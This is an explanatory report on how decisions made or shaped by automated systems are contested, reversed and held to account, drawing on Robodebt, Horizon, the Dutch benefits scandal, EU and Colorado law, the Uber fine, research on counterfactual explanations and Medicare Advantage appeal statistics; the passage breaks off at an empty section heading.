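# Reversing AI-driven decisions and assigning accountability for failures that surface late

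## What it means to reverse a decision and to be accountable for it

Governments, companies and other institutions use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a job, a loan, medical care or access to paid work. An AI-driven decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or materially shapes before a human approves it. That person is the decision subject. The institution that uses the system is the deployer, and the organisation that builds or supplies it is the developer.

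Much of this software is not strictly AI. Senators writing in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* noted that automated decisions predate AI and include those made by traditional rules-based systems, such as one that calculates a payment from a formula. In *Robodebt*, an essay on an Australian debt-recovery scheme, the policy scholar Don Moynihan describes automation as the use of data to create default decisions, with or without AI. A default takes effect unless someone steps in. Some wrong defaults stand for years before anyone able to act recognises the error, and that interval is the discovery lag. After it, reversing the decision and holding someone to account for it can each mean several different things.

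### The chain behind one decision

Suppose a man's housing benefit stops in March because software has found a mismatch between his declared income and a tax record. A series of choices led to the letter he receives. Somebody wrote a rule for what counts as a mismatch or, if the system uses machine learning, assembled past cases from which the software derived a statistical pattern. A developer turned the rule or pattern into a working product. The deployer, here a benefits agency, connected the product to live records, set the threshold for an alert, and decided whether an alert would lead to a phone call, a manual check or a stopped payment. The software then produced its output, which might be a sum of money, a score or a flag on a file. An official may have examined that output, signed it without looking, or never seen it.

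The process ends with the person the decision affects, whose actions can matter as much as the official's. In the Australian scheme, Moynihan writes, the government treated a recipient's failure to reply as acceptance of the debt.

A wrong result gives little indication of which step caused it. The tax record may include another man's wages. The rule may produce a wrong answer from a correct record, or the software may calculate correctly and the law may prescribe a ruinous penalty for a small discrepancy. Correcting the tax record helps the person affected only if the record is wrong.

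Software faults also spread differently from clerical ones. A clerk who misreads a payslip harms one claimant, and the next clerk will probably read the next payslip correctly. A wrong line in a program produces the same wrong result in every file that meets its conditions until someone changes it. Running the calculation again won't reveal the error, because the program returns the same answer. However, proof of the fault in one case is strong evidence about all similar cases, so an institution can in principle correct them together. This is easiest with a fixed rule that applies to everyone, and harder with an intermittent bug or a model whose behaviour changes as its developers train it on new examples.

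### Three cases

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from current and former recipients of income support. The law tied benefits to what a person actually earned each fortnight. The department instead took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often one figure for a whole year, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the recipient had declared. If the recipient could not explain the difference, the department demanded money back. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes each step of this process.

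Averaging income over a year can make truthful declarations look false. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in steady work from July to December, then lost the job and lived on benefit from January to June, truthfully declaring no income. Spread over the 26 fortnights of the financial year, the A$26,000 becomes A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden wages for the thirteen fortnights on benefit.

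A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Before the scheme, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, asking employers for details when necessary. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left it to recipients to disprove the figures. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

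In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches, accounting software developed by a company that became part of Fujitsu. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in the software sometimes made branch accounts show losses that had never occurred, and that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the rollout. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data was reliable and used its contracts with the postmasters who ran the branches to hold them responsible for the shortfalls. Between 2000 and 2013, it also prosecuted postmasters and others in England and Wales based on Horizon data. Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for money that was never missing.

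*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how the system behind the childcare benefits scandal worked. The Benefits department of the tax administration had paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005. Parliament had passed the governing law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. Under an "all or nothing" approach, a small administrative error could oblige a parent to repay a whole year's allowance. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they also refused a personal repayment plan, so the parent had to repay the debt in 24 equal instalments or risk losing a car or a home.

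A self-learning risk model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, selected suspect applications for officials to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later established that the model had used applicants' nationality, and that the processing was discriminatory at least from March 2016 to October 2018. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that 10,000 or more people had been labelled as fraudsters.

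Of the Dutch, Horizon and Robodebt cases, only the Dutch one involved a model that learned from data, and much of the damage there came from the recovery rules. Those rules also affected parents whom no model had singled out, because officials stopped payments to everyone using a childcare organisation they suspected of fraud. Horizon was bookkeeping software with bugs. Robodebt ran on fixed business rules that the royal commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described as "extremely rigid" and unchanged until a person rewrote them. The government had considered AI and, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, consulted Data61, the data-science arm of the national science agency, which warned that the data might not be good enough.

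These are still the best long records available, since most machine-learning systems in public use are too new to have left anything similar. Each case has run from adoption through years of denial to discovery and repayment, and inquiries with the power to demand documents have examined all of them. The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. The Horizon inquiry heard 298 witnesses and examined close to 2.3 million pages, according to the NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. In the Netherlands, a second and fuller parliamentary inquiry followed the 2020 report, and the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) examined how the scandal could have happened.

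The lessons of these cases apply to AI more at some steps than at others. Officials can trust an output too much, or fear the consequences of admitting a fault, whatever kind of system produced it. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, draws that comparison between Horizon and the machine learning that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses to flag possible benefit fraud. The department admits that it has only a limited ability to monitor that tool for bias. Finding the fault will probably be harder with a learned model than it was in Robodebt, where anyone who had the documents could state the averaging rule in a sentence and show that it was wrong. A learned model may contain no rule that can be stated that way. All three cases are also known because they were large scandals, so they do not show how often automated decisions go wrong in ordinary use.

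### Four meanings of reversal

In the earlier example, a man's housing benefit stopped in March. If the agency discovers in September that the tax record belonged to somebody else, the least it can do is change the outcome from then on by resuming payments in October. He would still be short of six months' rent, and his file would still show a period in which he had no entitlement.

Annulment goes further because the agency or a court treats the March decision as though it had never been made. Payments for the missing months fall due, and any penalty or fraud marker based on the decision loses its justification. The Federal Court of Australia reasoned this way in November 2019 when it declared, in the case of a Robodebt recipient named Amato, that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. A debt based only on that data had therefore been unfounded from the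 day the department raised it.

But annulling the decision does not undo the effects it had while it stood. If the man borrowed at high interest in April and lost his flat in July, six months of back payments will not return the flat. Restoration means putting him, as nearly as money and other measures can, where he would have been without the error. Robodebt recipients took out loans and sold their cars to pay, Moynihan writes, and the later refunds covered only the payments. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, said that some people whose convictions the courts had quashed in 2020 and 2021 were still waiting in July 2025 for full compensation. No ruling or compensation scheme can restore some losses, such as the years that families spent apart because of the Dutch benefits scandal. Hundreds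 of children were taken from their parents' homes as a result of it, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

Reversing a decision does not stop the system that made it, which may be producing the same letter for someone else that afternoon. Robodebt shows how long an institution can keep using a system after some of its decisions have been reversed. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department complied in those cases but went on averaging other people's income. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it to nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling on the method.

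A person who asks for a reversal and an agency that offers one may mean different things. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would raise no more debts on averaged data alone, but this applied only to future debts. It did not announce until May 2020 that it would refund or cancel the debts it had already raised that way.

### Accountability, blame and liability

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or a whole organisation, must explain and justify some conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, minister, parliament, court, auditor or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of the word as praise for government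 that behaves well, and it can be tested.

Accountability requires that consequences be possible, though they need not follow in every case, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister. Transparency alone is not enough, because an agency that publishes its algorithm has given a potential forum information it could use but has not yet answered to anyone.

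The man with the stopped benefit is not a forum in this sense either. He can complain, but he cannot summon the official who set the threshold, let alone the developer. He depends on a body that can, and that body relies on what the actor tells it. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in early 2017, he asked about its legal basis. Senior officials at the Department of Social Services replied that the plan had changed since their own lawyers had doubted its legality. The royal commission found that explanation untrue. The Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers used his report to defend the scheme. The Dutch committee likewise found that its parliament had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

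Delay makes the forum's work harder still, because accountability mostly happens after the event. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Both tasks need records and people who remember what happened.

Blame is narrower than accountability. It is a judgement that a particular person did wrong. Giving an account can lead to blame, approval, or the conclusion that everyone followed a bad rule. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and it may exist without personal blame. In May 2020 Australia's Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the unjust enrichment claim in a class action over Robodebt. Such a claim depends on whether the government had any right to the money, so an official's good faith is no defence. The government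 settled the action for A$112 million without admitting liability (Yee-Fui Ng, *Robogovt*, 2025).

An inquiry can also condemn conduct without establishing liability. The Horizon inquiry has found "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions, but statute bars it from determining criminal or civil liability. Its first volume dealt with the harm and the compensation schemes. It left the question of who was at fault for later, as The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* noted.

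The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 to take responsibility for the benefits scandal. The resignation was a consequence in Bovens's sense, and a heavy one, but it fell on the whole government. The committee whose report led to it had no mandate to examine the role of lower-ranking officials.

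## How a person can challenge a single decision

The man in the earlier example lost his housing benefit because the agency's software matched his claim to someone else's wages. To get the decision changed, he has to find out that software was involved, learn why it flagged him, see the data it used and have the wrong entry corrected. Then a person with authority has to review the case. If that fails, he can try a tribunal or a court. Each step depends on the one before it, because he cannot correct an entry he has never seen, and a reviewer who receives no new facts has little reason to change anything.

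Whether he can insist on any of this depends on where he lives and on how much of the decision the software made.

### Which decisions the law covers

The main provision in the European Union is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A deployer relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, as it may for a benefits agency, that law must provide the safeguards. Freiesleben,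 Meding and König point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that the GDPR barely spells out what contesting a decision involves.

A deployer can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The Court of Justice made a related way to avoid it harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either of them, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to. The judgment helps less when a lender weighs the score against a good deal of other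 information, and national courts have to decide how strongly the lender relied on the score.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could decide by software alone even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. The Paypers' *EU Council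 backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The present Article 22 remains the law until the two institutions agree on a text.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a deployer's decision can ask for a clear explanation of its main elements and of the part a high-risk AI system played in it. High-risk uses include many in employment, education, credit and public benefits. The article gives no right to have the decision reviewed. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament has since approved a delay for standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026). Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk, so people probably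 cannot rely on it before then.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened this part of it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make significant decisions by software alone on most lawful grounds. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that ministers can clarify by regulation.

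The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* reaches more decisions than Article 22 but gives the people it covers weaker rights. The act includes decisions that software "materially influences", which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so a human signature does not take a decision outside the act. It has large exemptions, including for most services that health-care providers and health insurers handle under federal privacy law. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the official summary, the General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It replaces a 2024 AI law and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

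### From notice to a hearing

A letter that reads "your application was unsuccessful" gives the recipient no reason to suspect that software made the decision. The GDPR requires deployers to tell people about fully automated decisions, and many do so in a long privacy notice. Even people who know software is involved may not know what they can ask for. PPC Land reported that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch data protection authority did not know they had a right to human intervention.

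In Colorado, a deployer can meet its first duty of notice with a prominent public notice or a link near the point of the transaction. An applicant can learn from this that a lender uses scoring software, but not whether the software counted against her. A second duty partly fills this gap by requiring the deployer to describe the decision and the software's role in it, in plain language, within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The act excludes advertising, so neither duty helps someone who never saw a job advertisement because software showed it to other people.

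Next, the person needs reasons specific enough to dispute. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a technical account of every step would be sufficient. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

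The Court added that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. Such a statement can be true and easy to understand but still hide the error, as the refused loan below shows.

Colorado's act requires less disclosure at this stage. A refused applicant can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data used. The act guarantees only the human reviewer access to the principal factors behind the output. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt more detailed rules on disclosure.

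To challenge a reason, a person also needs to see the data behind it. The man whose benefit was stopped for "undeclared income" can dispute this once he sees the employer's name and realises that he never worked there. The GDPR entitles him to a copy of his data and to have inaccuracies corrected. But the wrong entry may have come from the tax office, and unless that office corrects its own file, the agency may import the mistake again next month.

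The right to correct data has limits even when everyone agrees on the facts. Colorado exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction, so a borrower can have a wrongly recorded missed payment removed but cannot demand a correction to the risk score built on it. Correcting a file also does not restart payments that were stopped because of an error in it, since somebody has to make the decision again.

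In human review, a person with the authority, information and time to change a decision reconsiders it. Colorado's unusually specific definition requires the deployer to choose a trained reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. For a refused lease, this would mean reading the payment records or references as well as the tenant's score. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

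The right to this review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define that phrase, though the attorney general must write rules on the section that contains it. An employer that rejects 5,000 applicants for one low-paid post could argue that reading even a tenth of the files would cost too much. The limit may therefore matter most when a deployer makes many decisions that are each worth little to it, which is also when automation is most attractive.

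If the deployer will not change its decision, the person needs to turn to an outside body. In the EU, people can complain to a data protection authority, go to court, or do both. Benefit claimants can usually also appeal to a tribunal, under rules that are not specific to automated decisions. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new act. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. An applicant whose lender ignores a request for review cannot sue under the act but can still sue under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

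### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a complaint against Uber about drivers' accounts on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The case went to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the largest fine so far for fully automated decisions about people.

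The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022. When software flagged a driver for possible fraud, it suspended the account, and the driver could no longer earn through Uber. Low customer ratings led to temporary and sometimes permanent deactivation. According to CNIL, the Dutch authority found that these decisions involved no human intervention and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The rating rule may have been a simple threshold, but Article 22 applies whether or not a system learns from data.

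Uber denies much of this. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 who were deactivated in Europe in 2021 for low ratings. That figure covers only one year and one ground, so it leaves out the fraud suspensions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and there is no final ruling. The fine may well change. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR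 fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

A fine does not compensate drivers, even if it survives appeal, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for damages. A finding that a human should have looked at a fraud alert also does not establish whether the alert was wrong. A driver who wants to show that he took a long route because the road was closed still needs the trip record.

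He would probably have no rights under Colorado's act if Uber treated him as an independent contractor, because the act's employment provisions cover only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship.

### Contestation and recourse

The driver with the closed road wants to show that the decision was wrong, which is contestation. A driver who accepts that his ratings were too low may instead ask how to raise them and get back on the platform, which is recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes contestation as an attempt to change a past decision and recourse as an attempt to change a future one.

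Recourse and contestation also rest on different assumptions. Recourse assumes that the decision is sound and the deployer is helpful. A person contesting a decision suspects an error, and the deployer may prefer that nobody find it, since it could lose money or trust by admitting it. The philosophers Huang and Grote therefore ask what information would let a layperson demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Their standard requires only enough to trigger a review, which a person can provide by showing a serious possibility of error.

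Much of the technical work on explaining machine-learning decisions is meant to support recourse, usually through counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. A program finds one by searching for a slightly altered version of the person's data that reverses the result. This takes little computation, doesn't require disclosing how the model works, and produces a sentence anyone can understand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularised the method in 2017, suggested that it could also help people contest decisions.

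### A refused loan

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to a woman who earns 40,000 a year and tells her that she would have been accepted with 5,000 more in income. The lender accepts applicants whose debt payments take up no more than 36 per cent of their income. According to its file, she pays 16,200 a year, or 40.5 per cent. The same payments would be exactly 36 per cent of an income of 45,000, so the explanation is true. This example uses a fixed rule to make the arithmetic visible, but a lender using a learned model could give the same explanation.

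Suppose the 16,200 includes 3,600 for a car loan that she finished repaying last year. Her real payments are 12,600, or 31.5 per cent of her income, so she qualified all along. The explanation mentions only her income, which the lender has recorded correctly. If she treats this as advice, she may spend a year looking for better-paid work to offset a debt she no longer has.

Another counterfactual would have exposed the mistake: "With debt payments of 14,400 or less, you would have been accepted." She could have added up her payments, seen that they were already below that figure, and asked what the lender had counted. Both counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, and a program that searches for the smallest or most practical change won't necessarily return the one that reveals the error. Huang and Grote make this point with a mortgage applicant whose recorded debt ratio is wrong. Because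 such errors can occur anywhere in a file, they recommend showing applicants the whole record, asking whether it is right, and rerunning the application after any correction.

An error in the program would be harder for her to find. Suppose the file is accurate but the software counts one of her loans twice. The lender produces the counterfactual with the same software, so the explanation would contain the same error. To find it, she would need to see both the data and the total or ratio that the program calculated from it.

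Explanations designed to help people get a better decision can leave out evidence of discrimination. Programs designed for recourse omit statements such as "If you were ten years younger, you would have been accepted" because nobody can change their age. Yet that statement might be the most useful one a lender could give someone contesting the decision. Huang and Grote observe that the features people can change rarely overlap with the features a lender must not use, so one counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both recourse and contestation. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can choose a harmless one, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

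Disclosing every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical, because features have to be tested in combination as well as singly. A hiring model might favour white men but treat white women and Black men no better than a rejected Black woman, so changing only her race or only her sex would not reveal the bias. Ten suspect features with one alternative value each produce 1,023 combinations.

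### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues examine mathematically what an explanation can prove. In their model, a lender accepts an applicant if her estimated probability of repaying, p̂(x̃), exceeds a threshold τ. Here x̃ is the data on file and p̂ is the trained model's estimate. The correct decision, given the kinds of data the lender uses, would compare the true probability for her true data, p(x), with the same threshold. The decision can therefore go wrong because the file is wrong, the estimate is wrong, or both.

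Suppose a counterfactual shows that a model refuses an applicant with an income of 40,000 but would accept her at 40,050. She may reasonably argue that applicants this similar deserve the same answer. If she is right, the model is wrong about at least one of them, but perhaps it should have refused both. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when such an intuition is correct, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. They reach similar results for two other common methods, LIME, which estimates how much each feature pushes the result up or down, and Anchors, which finds conditions that are nearly enough to determine the result. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak support for reversing any particular decision.

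They propose three stronger kinds of evidence. The simplest is incorrect data, like the repaid car loan, when correcting it would change the decision. To use it, the applicant needs to see her file and find out what the model would decide with the right figures. Their proof assumes that the model is sound, which a lender that relies on it can hardly dispute.

A person can also challenge a decision by presenting a relevant fact that the model never considered. A loan applicant may have signed a contract for a better-paid job starting next month, or a student whose essay was flagged by cheating-detection software may have dated drafts of it. In theory, considering more evidence doesn't make decisions wrong more often, on average, if the evidence is used as well as possible. But the lender has no model that includes the new contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

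The third kind is disagreement among equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender trains 100 models on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers used in training, and all of them pass its accuracy test. If 65 refuse the applicant and 35 accept her, at least 35 are wrong, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues use the smaller share as a lower bound on the probability that a model trained this way gives the wrong answer for her. The bound describes the training process, not the particular refusal she received, which may still be correct. A split like this is a good reason for a human to review the decision, but it isn't enough on its own to justify granting the loan.

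All three arguments appeal to the lender's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so it should welcome proof that it has misjudged one of them. The paper acknowledges that many real disputes are adversarial, and leaves open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate in those cases.

### A right to test the system

Stewart (2026), an independent researcher, starts from that conflict in *Beyond Explanation* and proposes a legal right to evidence. He describes five ways a challenge can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, may know it but be unable to check it, may have evidence but nowhere to take it, may face a reviewer with no clear standards, or may win and see nothing corrected. He argues that explanation laws mostly address the first problem, and his proposal addresses the second.

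Under the proposal, a person who receives an adverse decision could ask within 30 days to test the software. She would submit up to about 50 altered versions of her own data to the same version of the model that made the decision, and would see the resulting scores but not the model's inner workings. In one of Stewart's examples, hiring software gives a 58-year-old a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The higher score would not automatically get her the job, but it would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

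Huang and Grote propose a similar idea, in which the person chooses repeated queries, but they put more weight on the need for help. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination suit over employers' use of personality tests. He knew his diagnosis, but may not have realised that it mattered to the test. They suggest case workers who know the law, the subject and the model, and who can tell people what to ask. They would also limit the number of queries, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer other people's private information. However, a tight limit makes it easier to miss the error.

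Stewart supports his proposal with a review of 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they obtained at least partial evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they obtained none. In that one case, California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits after a public outcry. Good explanations did not seem to help by themselves, since claimants failed in all four cases where they received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

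These figures cannot show that access to evidence helps claimants win. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, and strong cases may be more likely both to obtain documents and to succeed. Stewart acknowledges this and presents the pattern as a diagnosis, not as a causal effect. His coding may also make the pattern look stronger. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if claimants could make specific, testable allegations and no access if their allegations stayed general, so well-founded claims were more likely to be counted as having access to evidence.

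One person did all the coding, and two tables give different counts of finished cases without access, 11 and 13. Some classifications also look doubtful. Stewart counts *Twitter v. Taamneh* as a case in which the claimants had full access to evidence and lost because of Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' content. But the US Supreme Court decided it under anti-terrorism law, before the claimants could obtain documents from the company.

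The argument for access does not depend on the success rates. The woman with the repaid car loan cannot dispute a total that nobody has shown her, however clearly the lender explains its refusal. It is less certain that a right to test the system would work in practice. A company could program its system to recognise test queries and treat them more favourably, as some carmakers did with engines to pass emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently. He concedes that many people would need professional help, and proposes publicly funded testing services and standard tests that run on request.

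It is also unclear how much of this the law already provides. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all three of their kinds of evidence, because it lets people express a view and requires deployers to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. The Court of Justice did not recognize so broad a right in SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet. Colorado's act will let a refused applicant ask which version of the software the lender used, but gives her no right to rerun that version with the correct figures.

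## How often appeals and human review correct wrong decisions

A right to challenge a decision helps only if people use it and the reviewer is able and willing to change the decision. Some of the most complete figures on appeals and reversals come from American health insurance, where many insurers must report how often they refuse to cover treatment and how often they reverse those refusals.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

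Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. In 2024, 33 million people were in Medicare Advantage, a version run by private insurers. Almost all members need the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorisation, for some services, usually expensive ones such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay. Insurers use AI in some of these reviews, but the published figures do not separate denials that software influenced from those that staff made without it. The figures therefore describe appeals in a partly automated system and cannot be used to measure how often the AI is wrong.

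Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7 per cent) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials (about 470,000), and the insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of those (about 380,000) in full or in part. About 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

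A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, although the patient waits for treatment either way. If a doctor left out a test result and sent it with the appeal, the insurer was right both to deny the first request and to approve the second.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. Both figures look worse than those for 2024, but the two years can't be compared directly because the 2025 figures cover only the six largest insurers, leave out urgent requests and weight each insurer by its membership. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of appeals behind the percentage, so one that reports reversing 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or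 received none.

The same analysis found lower reversal rates of 47 per cent in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Unlike these plans, Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its own denial. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this prospect makes insurers examine the first appeal more carefully. That is plausible but unproven, because the plans also differ in their patients and treatments.

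### The denials nobody appealed

An 80 per cent reversal rate doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong, because it covers only the denials that people appealed. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of them, and 80 of the appeals succeed. If appeals always produce the right answer, 80 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were right. The insurer's total number of mistakes could still be anywhere from 80 to 980, depending on how many of the other 900 denials were wrong.

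Suppose 1,000 claims are denied, 100 of those denials are appealed, and 80 of the appealed denials were wrong. If q is the share of the 900 unappealed denials that were wrong, the total number of wrong denials is 80 + 900q. Applying the 80 per cent rate to all 1,000 denials gives 800 wrong denials, which is correct only if the people who appealed resemble the people who did not. The same calculation for Medicare Advantage in 2024 gives a range of 380,000 to 4 million wrong denials.

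Unappealed denials could be wrong either more or less often than appealed ones. Doctors won't spend time appealing a case they think is hopeless, which would make unappealed denials more likely to be correct. But patients also give up because they are very ill or don't understand the denial letter, and their denials may be wrong as often as any others.

It is hard to estimate from appeals how many denials were wrong overall. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials for certain medical equipment and supplies in 2022, and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. They appealed 19.6 per cent of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport, and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. Perhaps people denied equipment appealed only when they had a very strong case, or perhaps reviewers made more mistakes about equipment. Fewer appeals do not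 reliably mean stronger ones. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, for example, Kaiser had both the smallest share of denials appealed, 1.6 per cent, and the lowest reversal rate, 51.0 per cent.

Public arguments about AI errors often overlook that reversal rates cover only the decisions people appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responds to social media posts claiming that the insurer UnitedHealth uses an AI with a 90 per cent error rate to deny care. The underlying lawsuit dates from November 2023 and has not been decided. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a suit of this kind in which the plaintiffs inferred a high error rate because more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed.

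Official figures can be misread in the same way. A letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026) cites a 2018 inspector general report as finding that 75 per cent of denied requests "were overturned on appeal". That figure covers only the denials that were appealed, and the 2018 report found that patients and providers had appealed only about 1 per cent of all denials.

We can learn about the other denials by sampling them. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general's office took a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts and doctors re-examined the files and found that about 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80 per cent and is much better evidence about the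 typical denial, although the sample is now seven years old and does not show which denials involved software.

### Reviewers paid from the savings

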